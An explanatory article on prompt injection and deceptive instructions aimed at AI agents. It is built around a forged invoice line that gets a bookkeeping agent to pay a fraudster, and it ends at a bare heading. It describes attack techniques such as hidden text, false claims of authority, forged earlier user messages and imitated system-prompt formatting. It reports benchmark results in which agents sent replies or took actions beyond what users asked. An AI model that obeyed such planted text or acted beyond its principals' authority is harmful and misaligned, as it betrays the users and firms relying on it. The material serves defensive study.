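# Deceptive instructions aimed at AI agents and how to classify them

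## How an AI agent reads text and acts on it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending an email, paying a bill, deleting a file or running code. To carry out a user's task, the agent reads messages, web pages and files, and much of what it does depends on what it reads. Anyone who can put text in front of an agent therefore has some chance of steering it, and some people write text to do this. A deceptive instruction is text that gets an agent to act by misrepresenting or concealing its source, its purpose or the facts.

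Security researchers mainly call this problem prompt injection, which roughly means planting instructions that the people in charge of a model never authorised. The programmer Simon Willison named it in September 2022. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues extended the idea to third-party text, such as a web page or an incoming email, which the agent reads while working but none of its principals wrote. An agent's principals are the people or organisations whose instructions it should follow, such as its user or the company that operates it. In direct injection, the person using the system types in the attack, while in indirect injection the attacker places it in third-party text and waits for an agent to read it.

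For example, a bookkeeper at a small firm might ask an agent to summarise an emailed invoice. The agent can read the firm's mailbox, send messages and make payments from the firm's account. The invoice is genuine except for one added line below the total, in which a fraudster tells AI assistants that the supplier has changed banks and asks them to pay the balance into a new account that day. Whether the agent makes the payment depends on how the model handles that line and on what the software around the model permits.

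### What the model receives

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates which token is likely to come next. It builds its output by adding one token at a time and repeating the calculation on the longer sequence. The model's context is all the text available to it as it produces that output, whatever its source. Instructions and documents reach the model through the same input.

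Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct injections, write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. Here s is the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever built the application), u is the user's message, and d is a set of data segments such as retrieved documents, tool outputs and memory contents. A well-trained model should follow s and u and treat d strictly as data. Although the notation separates these parts, the model receives them as one continuous sequence.

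The harmony format, which OpenAI documents for its open-weight gpt-oss models of August 2025, shows how messages from different sources form a single row of tokens. Each message consists of a special token that marks the start, a short header with the source's role (system, developer, user, assistant or the name of a tool), a second special token, the content, and a token that marks the end. The next message follows immediately. The start marker is number 200006 in the model's vocabulary, and each word of an invoice is also one or more numbers in that vocabulary. The model has learned from training what the markers usually mean, but they do not enforce any separation between messages.

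The application sets the role labels, according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) public account of how its models should behave. A label records how text arrived, so it is limited evidence of who wrote it. The Model Spec defines the user role as input from end users, or a catch-all for data that someone wants to give the model. If the bookkeeper pastes the invoice into the chat instead of letting the agent fetch it, the fraudster's line gets the same user label as the bookkeeper's own messages.

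### From text to action

In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) distinguish an agent from a language model by its effect on the world. A model that only writes can do harm, for instance by producing defamatory falsehoods, but a human still has to interpret the output and act on it. An agent makes changes itself, reads the results, and continues from there.

An AI agent acts by writing text that the surrounding software carries out. In OpenAI's harmony format, the developer's message lists the available functions, each with a name, a description and the form its arguments take. To call one, the model writes a message with the function's name in the header and the arguments in the body, ending with a token that signals a tool call. The software then stops the model, runs the function, appends the result to the context as a new message under the tool's name, and feeds the whole sequence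 back into the model. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, and the model calls a weather function with the city as its argument. The function returns "sunny" and a temperature of 20, and the model continues with that result in its context. A payment works the same way, with an account number as an argument instead of a city.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's cycle in six steps. The agent receives the developer's and user's prompts, retrieves material from a database if it has one, reasons about a plan if its design includes that, and writes a tool call. The software then executes the call and adds the result to the context, and the cycle restarts from retrieval. Text that enters the context on one pass normally stays there for later passes, so an instruction that had no effect while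 the agent was reading an invoice is still there when the agent opens the payment tool.

An agent's memory and permissions also affect what an attacker can achieve. Memory is the set of notes that the software saves from one session and feeds into later ones, so an instruction saved there can resurface during an unrelated task. Permissions determine which calls the software will execute. OpenAI's Model Spec describes a "scope of autonomy" that can list the allowed tools, a maximum cost and a latest time. It compares this to the security principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its job requires. An agent without a payment tool could not pay anyone, though it could still write a misleading summary of the invoice.

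### The published order of authority

Instructions from different sources can conflict, so the companies that train models publish a ranking of those sources. In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the top level is "root", a set of rules that nobody can override in a conversation. The lower levels, in descending order, are system messages (which only OpenAI supplies), the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that context alone can override. The model's own earlier messages, the results of tool calls, and quoted or untrusted text have no authority by default. The model should treat any instruction it finds there as information about the text that contains it.

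OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* illustrates the ranking with two requests. The model should generally roast a user who asks for it, because the request outranks a low-level default against abuse. It should refuse to help a user make a bomb, because a hard safety rule outranks the user.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* has a similar structure. Its principals are Anthropic, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. The ranks in this table come from Damianakis and Psounis, who condensed several vendors' documents into tiers. The model maker's own rules rank above every row.

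| Source of text | Who controls the wording | In the invoice case | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | The company that built the agent | A description of the bookkeeping job and the tools | High |
| User's messages | The bookkeeper | The request for a summary | Medium |
| Tool results | Whoever wrote what the tool returns | The email and the attached invoice | None |
| Retrieved pages and documents | Their authors | The supplier's website | None |
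| Automatically stored memory | The software, drawing on earlier sessions | A note on when this supplier usually gets paid | None |

Damianakis and Psounis caution that these tiers are a summary, not a standard, and the sources differ on some details. OpenAI's harmony guide ranks the assistant's own messages above tool results, while its Model Spec gives neither any authority. How far to trust retrieved material is even less settled. Wang and colleagues call a retrieval database only partially trusted because some attackers get text into it, though they report that most studies treat it as trusted.

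"None" is also only a default. A user who asks a coding agent to add a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's README file, even though the model receives the README as a tool result. In October 2025, OpenAI clarified that relevant tool outputs may carry implied authority when that fits what the user intends. Under this clarification, the model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low-risk, and ask when an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects. In the remaining cases, it should make its best guess and say so prominently in its answer. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since then, but the summary of the 18 August 2026 revision in its *Model Release Notes* lists no change to the order of authority.

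### A trained habit

This ranking takes effect through training and doesn't block anything outright. As Riedl and Desai outline, a model first learns to predict the next token across a huge quantity of raw text. Developers then fine-tune it, first on prompts paired with preferred responses and then on judgements of its own outputs, which makes some kinds of response more probable than others. If the examples include enough documents containing stray instructions, and the preferred responses don't follow them, the model probably won't follow the next one either. The probability depends on how closely the new document resembles those in training, and an attacker can write one that differs from them.

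OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals.

On an ordinary computer, a program without permission to change a file cannot change it, however the request is worded, because the operating system checks only the permission. Wang and colleagues trace prompt injection to the lack of a comparable separation between trusted and untrusted text inside a language model. Separators mark the parts of the context, but the model processes everything as one continuous sequence, and untrusted text can imitate trusted text. They describe the result as a competition for attention, the calculation that determines how much each earlier token weighs in producing the next one. A successful attack text shifts weight from the developer's instructions to itself.

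A real barrier has to be outside the model. For example, payment software can refuse any new account until a human approves it, whatever the model writes. Damianakis and Psounis report a working assumption among practitioners that the model's behaviour alone cannot make an agent safe once the agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can send data out. The bookkeeper's agent meets all three conditions even without a payment tool, because a mailbox alone is enough to meet them.

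### The invoice from reading to action

The first steps are the same whether or not the firm loses money.

1. The software assembles the context from the developer's instructions, the list of tools and the bookkeeper's request for a summary.
2. The model writes a call to the mailbox tool, asking for the attachment.
3. The software fetches the file, extracts its text and appends it as a tool result. The fraudster's line is now in the same sequence as the bookkeeper's request, and would be even if the fraudster had printed it in white on white.
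4. The model calculates its next output from everything in that sequence.

In the harmless run, that output is a summary of the invoice: the supplier, the goods, a total of $4,200 and the due date. The model adds that the invoice contains a request, addressed to AI assistants, for payment into a new account, and that it has paid nothing. It asks whether the bookkeeper recognises the change. An example of a good response in OpenAI's Model Spec follows the same pattern. A user pastes in an article on productivity that ends with a request to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The assistant drafts the summary the user wanted, points out the odd request, and says it will send nothing unless the user asks again. If the model handling the invoice ignored the request without mentioning it, the money would be just as safe, but the bookkeeper would not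 learn that someone had tampered with the invoice.

In the other run, the output at step 4 is a call to the payment tool to send $4,200 to the account number in the fraudster's line. The software checks the call against the agent's permissions and executes the payment, because the agent may pay suppliers and the sum is under its limit. The bank's confirmation comes back as another tool result, and the model then writes the summary, which may or may not mention the payment. The bookkeeper had asked only for a summary, and the fraud required no stolen password or software flaw.

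A human assistant who did this would be legally liable for exceeding their authority. In Riedl and Desai's example, an agent with permission to spend $100 who spends $150 owes the principal the other $50. A software agent cannot owe anything, so the firm bears the loss unless it can recover the money from the fraudster, the bank or the agent's supplier.

The case gets harder if the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the invoice. Genuine invoices are full of instructions (pay within thirty days, quote this reference, use this account), and an agent that ignored them all could not do the job. Wang and colleagues call such work context-dependent and criticise existing benchmarks for mostly leaving it out, which makes defences look better than they are if they simply keep third-party text out of the agent's decisions. When the agent's task is to pay, a genuine payment line and a forged one can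 have the same wording and position on the page and differ only in whose account they give.

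## What makes an instruction deceptive

A forged payment instruction can have the same wording as a genuine one, so the wording alone cannot make it deceptive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional philosophical definition of deceiving someone as intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false.

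### The conditions for deceiving someone

A lie deceives someone only if they believe it. If an agent reports an odd line in an invoice and pays nothing, the fraudster has tried to deceive it and failed. But researchers have to classify failed attack texts as well as successful ones, so it makes sense to call a text deceptive if it depends on a falsehood to work, whether or not it succeeds.

A deceptive instruction must create a false belief, but it can do so with true statements. A fraudster could truthfully write that a new account is open for payments and leave the agent to infer that the supplier opened it. Philosophers call a true but misleading statement a palter.

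On the traditional definition, the deceiver also has to intend the false belief. If the supplier's clerk mistypes an account number, the agent may pay a stranger, but the clerk hasn't deceived it. Some philosophers hold that people can deceive by accident.

Finally, the deceiver has to know or believe that the belief they cause is false. The philosopher Thomas Carson weakens this condition, requiring only that the deceiver not believe it true. Suppose a man who has no idea whether a bridge is safe persuades someone that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. This is deception on Carson's version but not on the traditional one. Carson's version suits attack texts better, because an attacker who writes that a manager has approved a payment may neither know nor care whether one has.

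Some philosophers add that the deceiver must work through evidence. On this view, somebody who implants a belief by operating on a person's brain has not deceived them. The condition matters for models because some attack texts contain strings of characters with no readable meaning. Damianakis and Psounis count these strings among the ways of constructing an injection. Such a string gives the model no evidence, so it is more like the brain operation than like a forged invoice.

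Concealment is harder to classify. If someone hides part of a newspaper so that a friend won't read about an earthquake, some philosophers call this deception, while others say the friend is ignorant but not mistaken. Concealing the source of a text usually creates a false belief, because readers assume a source. If someone else adds an unsigned line to a supplier's invoice, readers will think the supplier wrote it.

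According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anything capable of having beliefs can be deceived, which may include chimpanzees, dogs and infants. Lying is narrower because a liar has to address someone they take to be a person, and the encyclopedia lists robots among the things that cannot be lied to. "Deceptive" is therefore a better word than "lying" for text aimed at an AI agent, but it is difficult to apply because an instruction is neither true nor false, and because philosophers dispute whether a model has beliefs.

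### What a command implies

Several theorists hold that a command cannot be a lie. *Can a Question Be a Lie?* (Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) cites two of them. Stuart Green reasons that a command has no truth value, and Andreas Stokke reasons that someone giving an order does not say anything, in his narrow sense of "say". Both accept that a command can mislead, and the encyclopedia likewise includes commands among the ways to deceive. An instruction can therefore be deceptive even if it cannot be a lie.

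A command can mislead through its presuppositions, the claims a speaker takes for granted instead of stating. In one experiment by Viebahn and colleagues, a speaker tells someone to keep in mind that John owns a Mercedes, knowing that John has no car. The 430 participants each judged three scenarios in one of four sentence types, including commands, on a seven-point scale. They rated every combination a clear lie, and their ratings for "misled" and "deceived" were close to the top of the scale. In an earlier experiment, participants also judged it a lie when a homeless man with no children asked a stranger for a pound for his ill son. His request resembles the fraudster's line because both use a falsehood to justify asking for money. Viebahn's *Lying with Presuppositions* reaches the same conclusion through a separate philosophical argument.

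An order to pay is neither true nor false, but it can imply things that are false. The line in the invoice, which a stranger wrote, makes false implications about its source (that the supplier wrote it), its authority (that its writer has the authority to direct the agent's payments), its purpose (that the money will settle the bill) and the facts (that the supplier has changed banks).

These experiments tested only presuppositions that particular words trigger, whereas a claim to authority often comes from the situation in which someone gives an order. Viebahn and colleagues leave open whether people would call a falsehood conveyed by the situation a lie. It can deceive even if they would not. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a person deceives others just by wearing a police uniform.

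### Whether a model can have a false belief

One reply is that capable models have beliefs, at least in the sense that their beliefs predict their behavior. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 prompts, giving a probability for some and a decision or a bet for others.

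Smolin and Wilder then looked for a single number z, between 0 and 1, that could account for all of a model's answers about a case. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision j, the relation is:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z)

Here aⱼ = 1 means the model decides "yes", logit is the logarithm of the odds, and αⱼ and βⱼ are constants fitted to each prompt. Since βⱼ must be positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If a model's answers to different prompts were unrelated, no value of z could predict them. For the most capable models, the value inferred from one group of answers put the others in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was much lower for weaker models.

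The belief also depends partly on the particular run. In Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, the reasoning a model had just written explained about half of the variation in the probabilities it gave for the same case. So if an agent comes to believe a supplier has changed banks, that belief may exist only in the run whose context contains the forged line.

One objection is that good predictions do not establish belief. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that models learn only to predict tokens, so any beliefs they have are about statistical correlations between tokens. On that view, no invoice could give a model a false belief about a bank account. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models believe anything. Each of their cases also involved a single decision, without tools or hostile text.

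Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that a model can act on a claim without holding it very firmly. They used system prompts to persuade Llama 3.3 70B Instruct of false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Unless the falsehood was blatant, the model generally acted on it in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. But it often dropped the claim when told to answer from common sense or when a second model argued with it. Its internal activity for the false claims also differed from its activity for facts it had learned in training. A fraudster could still exploit a weakly held claim, because the agent needs to act on it only once. An agent might also be less likely to drop a forged account number when challenged, because most of the claims in the study contradicted the model's training, whereas a model normally knows nothing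 about a small supplier's bank.

#### A test based on behaviour

Another reply defines belief by how the agent acts. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) say that an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false. One player deceives another if the first intentionally causes the second's decision, the second has a false belief in this sense, and the first does not share it.

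One example is a war game in which a defender is strong nine times out of ten. The attacker wants to attack only a weak defender, and it sees whether the defender stands its ground or retreats before deciding. A weak defender does best to stand its ground. The attacker then holds back, as it would if it knew the defender was strong, but it would have attacked if it had known the defender was weak. Under the test, this behavior is enough to show that the attacker falsely believes the defender is strong, without examining its internal workings.

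A researcher could apply the same test to the invoice with three sets of runs. In the first, the agent sees only the forged line. In the second, it also sees reliable evidence that the new account belongs to the supplier. In the third, it sees the forged line and reliable evidence that the account belongs to a stranger. If the agent pays in the first two sets and refuses in the third, it was acting as if the false claim were true. If it pays in the third set too, the false claim made no difference and the agent was just obeying the instruction. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the researcher would compare how often the agent pays in each set.

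Definitions of deception based on its effects have mostly been used for the opposite case, in which an AI system deceives people. *AI Deception* (2023) and a later work with the same main title (2025) both define deception this way to avoid deciding whether the system has intentions. Both still require the victim to form false beliefs, which a human victim can clearly do. When a fraudster deceives an AI agent, the fraudster clearly has intentions, but it is uncertain whether the agent has beliefs. The effects-based test therefore has to apply to the agent's beliefs, as it does in the definition by Sahbane and colleagues.

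The objection is that behaviour often fits several beliefs. An agent that pays the fraudster may be acting as if the supplier had changed banks, or as if the bookkeeper had approved the payment, and it may take further runs to tell which. The result could also depend on the wording. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models changed their decisions when the same choice was presented as a bet instead of a probability threshold, though the strongest models largely did not. A philosopher who thinks belief requires more than behaviour will say the test measures something other than belief.

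#### Deceiving the principal instead

The remaining reply places the false belief in a person, so it doesn't depend on whether the model has beliefs. According to the encyclopedia, someone can lie to people through a machine, for example by entering false answers at a bank's cash machine. On this view, the fraudster deceives the bookkeeper through the agent, because the bookkeeper believes the agent is only summarising an invoice.

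*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that included this kind of deception. In most of its 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In some scenarios, the competition also scored whether the agent misled the user about what it had done. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and the attack gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

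The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The 13 models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Amazon's Nova, DeepSeek, Kimi K2, Qwen3 VL, Meta's SecAlign-70B, and members of the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could see the whole earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which is usually not true of real attackers. The results show an attack can mislead a user through an agent, but Dziemian and colleagues did not require the attack text itself to contain a falsehood.

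What the principal believes afterwards doesn't show whether an instruction was deceptive, because it doesn't explain why the agent acted. Suppose an agent makes payments for a bookkeeper. It might obey an openly hostile order and then hide the payment, which deceives the bookkeeper even though the order contained no lie. Or it might believe a forged notice of changed bank details, pay, and report the payment accurately. The bookkeeper then knows that the money has gone to a new account, though perhaps not that the account is a thief's.

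The behavioural test is the most useful of these replies for sorting attack texts. It can be applied without settling whether models have minds, and it separates texts that need a falsehood to work from those that don't. Whether an attack also deceives the principal is worth recording separately.

### Four versions of the invoice line

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI agent to summarise an invoice, and a thief has added a visible line to it. The line orders any AI agent to pay the money into the thief's account, and admits that the thief has no connection with the supplier and no right to the money. If the agent pays, it has obeyed an instruction that no principal authorised, so this is a prompt injection. The instruction is not deceptive, though, because the line is truthful about its source, its purpose and the facts. The model might still treat the order as if it came from the bookkeeper,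 but that would be an error that nobody deceived it into making.

In another version, the line orders the payment and is falsely attributed to the firm's finance director. This is both an injection and a deception, provided the agent would have refused the same order from a stranger. An attacker may also be able to make the false claim without stating it. Damianakis and Psounis describe attack texts whose formatting imitates a more authoritative source, such as the system prompt, much as an impostor might wear a police uniform.

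Now suppose the real supplier prints a line in white text on a white page, asking AI agents to pay before the due date because the supplier would like the money sooner. Everything in the line is true. The model still receives the line, which is an injection if the agent pays without the bookkeeper's approval. Hiding the line can deceive the bookkeeper, who may assume the visible text is all the page contains. Damianakis and Psounis classify this kind of hiding as part of an attack's delivery, separate from how the attacker constructs the text. The hiding could also deceive the agent, if the agent would have asked for approval had it known that no human could see the line.

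In the last version, the fraudster replaces the supplier's account number in the ordinary payment details but gives the agent no orders. The bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the invoice, and the agent sends the money to the fraudster. This is deception without injection, because the agent followed its principal's instruction but relied on false information.

The table sorts these versions by their effect on the agent, with a genuine invoice in the remaining cell.

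| | Deceives the agent | Does not deceive the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives an instruction no principal authorised** | An order to pay that falsely claims to come from the finance director | The thief's open order; usually, the supplier's hidden but truthful request |
| **Gives no such instruction** | A false account number in the payment details | The supplier's real account number in the payment details |

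Every cell has an example, so deception and injection can each occur without the other. Damianakis and Psounis define injection by whether the attacker's text overrides the instructions of the application or the user, and both truthful and false orders can do that. The difference also affects which defence could work. A filter that removes orders addressed to AI agents might catch the thief's open demand, but it would find nothing to remove in the invoice with the false account number. To catch the false number, the firm would have to compare it with one it already knows to be the supplier's.

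## Prompt injection and how it differs from jailbreaking and code injection

A prompt injection succeeds when an agent follows an instruction that nobody in charge of it authorised, whether or not the instruction is deceptive. Several research groups have tried to define exactly when this happens, but their definitions give different results for some ordinary cases.

### The formal definition

Damianakis and Psounis start from the context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, made up of the system prompt, the user's message and the data the agent reads. An attacker writes a text x and places it in the user's message or in the data. The attacker wants the x that makes this probability as high as possible:

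Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True], where R is drawn from LLM(T(C, x))

| Symbol | Meaning | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| C | The context before the attack | The description of the bookkeeping job, the request for a summary, and the genuine invoice |
| x | The attacker's text | The line below the total |
| T(C, x) | The context with x placed in it | The same context, with the line now in the invoice |
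| R | The model's response | A summary, or a call to the payment tool |
| O | The attacker's objective | $4,200 in the fraudster's account |
| JUDGE(R, O) | A yes-or-no test of whether R achieves O in violation of the rules in force | True if the agent pays without the bookkeeper's authority |

The formula uses a probability because a model's output varies from run to run. If a line gets the money in 3 runs out of 100, its probability is 3%. An attacker will look for a better line, and no tester can try them all. Damianakis and Psounis put the number of possible 50-token texts at around 10²⁵⁰. A test with a few hundred known attacks can show that an agent is vulnerable, but not how vulnerable it is to the best attack.

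JUDGE has two conditions. Suppose the real supplier hides a line asking for prompt payment, and the bookkeeper has told the agent to pay everything due that week. The supplier gets what it wanted, which meets one condition, but JUDGE returns False because the bookkeeper authorised the payment.

An injection is direct if x is in the user's message and indirect if x is in the data. By this definition, the injection is direct when the bookkeeper pastes the fraudster's invoice into the chat, even though the bookkeeper is the victim. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reserves "direct" for injections by a malicious user, which fits this case better.

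### Where other definitions disagree

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) give an older definition in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*. They treat the user's job as a target task, made up of an instruction and some data. An attack changes the data so that the application carries out an injected task, chosen by the attacker, "instead of the target task". In their example, a hiring manager asks a model whether an applicant has three years' experience with a programming tool. The applicant adds a line to the CV telling the model to answer yes, and it does.

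The words "instead of" are too narrow for agents, which can do both the user's task and the attacker's. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, describe an attack on a coding agent connected to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The user asked the agent to deal with a reported problem, and the report contained the attacker's text. The attack had the agent work on the problem and also publish information from the user's private projects. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) avoids the difficulty by judging the two outcomes separately. The attacker's target can include a correct answer for the user as well as a violation, and the injected instruction never changes what the user asked for or authorised.

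Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define injection by authority. On their account, an indirect injection occurs when two things are true of an action a:

- at least one source of the instructions behind a is not an authenticated source, such as the logged-in user;
- H(a) = 0, where H(a) is 1 if the action serves the user's objective and 0 if it does not.

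H is an idealised function that specifies what a defence would need to determine, and Siu and colleagues don't claim that anyone can compute it reliably. In the invoice case, both conditions hold because the line comes from a stranger and a payment does not serve the user's request for a summary. A recipe that tells a cooking agent to bake at 350°F also comes from a stranger, but following it serves the user's request for dinner, so it is not an injection.

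Siu and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues' definition of prompt injection would cover the instructions in a recipe. That seems unfair, since baking at the stated temperature is part of the target task. The criticism does apply to detectors that flag every instruction in outside text.

Siu and colleagues' framework gives conflicting answers in a related case. A user asks an agent to buy ingredients, and the recipe page tells the agent which of the user's payment cards to use. Siu and colleagues call this a violation because only the user may choose the card, though they accept that the purchase serves the task. But their combined formula for a secure action would permit it, because the formula allows outside instructions whenever the action serves the task. The same problem arises when a bookkeeper asks an agent to pay an invoice that lists a forged account. Whether paying that account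 "serves the objective" depends on whether the objective is to pay the invoice as printed or to pay the supplier.

### Why no sentence is an injection in itself

Under all the definitions that refer to authority, an injection cannot be recognised by its wording alone. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asks for a summary, the sentence is content, and an agent that sends the report has exceeded its instructions. If the user asks the agent to carry out the steps in the document, the sentence is a command the user has adopted.

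The general argument has three premises:

1. A text is an injection only if following it goes beyond what the agent's principals authorised.
2. What they authorised depends on their request and on the system's policies, and neither is part of the text.
3. For any sentence, there is some request under which an agent may follow it and another under which it may not.

So nobody can tell from a sentence alone whether it is an injection. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) concludes that the same is true of actions. Whether deleting a file is legitimate or a violation, for example, depends on who ordered it and for what task. Chang and colleagues used this dependence as the basis for a nine-part classification of attacks.

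Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested it with 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in a pair were identical except for one clause, which in one version claimed that somebody had already authorised the assistant to reply, and in the other said that an automatic reply would be fine or made a similar request. They gave each email to an assistant under two user requests, one only to read and summarise it and the other to reply.

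Llama 3.3 70B replied more than 97% of the time when the user had asked for replies. When the user had asked only for a summary, it should never have sent anything, but it replied to 54.0% of the emails that falsely claimed authority and 49.8% of those that did not. The false claim made little difference, and the model mainly failed by not keeping to the user's request. Meta's SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model with extra training against injection, did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively.

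Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also gave the emails, without the user's request, to two of Meta's injection detectors. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59 at distinguishing the two versions. These scores support the argument less than they seem to, because a detector trained on such clauses could presumably learn to detect a claim of authority, though it still could not determine whether the claim was true or whether the user had asked for a reply anyway.

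#### Texts with no innocent reading

Premise 3 looks doubtful for the crudest attacks. It is hard to think of a good reason to publish a web page telling every AI system that reads it to abandon its instructions and send passwords to a stranger.

An agent may need to process instruction-like text without obeying it. A translator has to translate it, and a fraud analyst may want a list of every line like it. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when models discard such text instead. In one task, a model has to list every university named in a document that contains an inserted question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the inserted text answers "California". One that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. An ordinary security test would give the last two the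 same score, since neither obeys the inserted text.

Across 1,168 examples, none of the 48 combinations of model, settings and defence did well at both resisting the inserted text and preserving it. Llama 3.3 70B without a defence dropped the text in 3.5% of cases but obeyed it in 52.2%. With SecAlign training, it dropped the text in 29.0% of cases and obeyed it in 0.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped it in 32.3% and obeyed it in 14.8%. The inserted texts were harmless questions, sometimes with typical attack phrases around them, and Hermon and colleagues did not adapt them to each model, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models would resist a skilled attacker. They do show that a model can look secure partly because it drops text the user needs.

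A request can even make it right to *obey* the password demand, though a defender of the objection could accept all this and still deny that. A security tester, for example, might want an agent to obey it on a dummy account. But the objection is right about detection. In an ordinary mailbox, a line like this is excellent evidence of an attempted attack, and a filter that removes it will probably do little harm. The argument is about what makes a text an injection, so it is compatible with some texts almost always being injections.

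#### Requests that leave things unsaid

Premise 2 depends on there being a fact about what the user authorised, but often there hardly seems to be one. A user who tells an agent to "deal with the supplier's emails" has probably not considered whether that includes agreeing to a new price.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured how models fill such gaps with no attacker involved. In 300 scenarios, a user told an agent to handle a certain kind of request from a colleague without saying what was excluded, and the colleague then asked for something outside that scope. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the out-of-scope request 29.9% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. After the agent had seen earlier, legitimate requests from the same colleague, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. In a separate test, an email asked the agent to do a permitted task and also to send an outsider a message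 the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of scenarios, but in only 12% when the user had said that outside messages needed approval.

Vague instructions make it harder to tell what counts as injection, just as they make it harder to tell what a human assistant is authorised to do. Some cases are still clear, since no plausible reading of "summarise this invoice" includes paying a stranger. When an instruction has two plausible readings, the agent can ask which one was meant.

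An attacker can also forge evidence of what the user wants, which is a harder problem. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one model write and revise emails until an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a reply its user had not authorised. The revised emails worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common method was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email thread. The same emails worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

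Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove that some of these cases have no clean solution. In their proof, two situations look identical to the agent, but the user really approved the action in one and an attacker forged the approval in the other. Since the agent has the same evidence in both, it must act with the same probability p in both. It then carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − p. The two error rates always add up to 1, so reducing one raises the other by the same amount. Only new evidence helps, such as a phone call to the user. They do not claim that such a pair always exists, because that depends on what the agent can check.

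### Injection and jailbreaking

Willison's definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, separate the two attacks by target. Prompt injection targets an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, and can't happen without that joining, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters of the model itself. People often use "prompt injection" more loosely, for any text that gets a model to misbehave, which Willison (2024) complained about in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*.

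Damianakis and Psounis draw a similar line. A jailbreak gets a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse, so its goal defines it. An injection overrides an instruction from the application or the user, so its method defines it. Because one term concerns the goal and the other the method, a single attack can be either or both:

- **Injection only.** A customer gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor. This breaks the shop's rules, but there is nothing dangerous about the recommendation. The invoice fraud also belongs here, since safety training does not teach a model to refuse ordinary payments.
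- **Jailbreak only.** A user with direct access to a model, and no system prompt in place, talks it into giving forbidden information by having it play a grandmother. There is no application or other user whose instructions the request could override.
- **Both.** A web page gets a research agent to write instructions for a weapon when its user had asked for a summary of the page.

Siu and colleagues would instead classify the weapon case as only an injection, because they define jailbreaking as something a logged-in user does, and here the instruction comes from a web page. They also point out that an agent that resists jailbreaks may not resist injection. For example, a customer-service agent might refuse every request for a weapon but still reveal its employer's confidential pricing method to a customer who tells it to ignore the rule against doing so.

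According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two widely used threat lists, the 2025 OWASP list and MITRE ATLAS, instead treat jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The company sells security products, but it rightly warns that a product promising "prompt injection protection" may have been built for either problem, so buyers need to ask which.

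### The comparison with SQL injection

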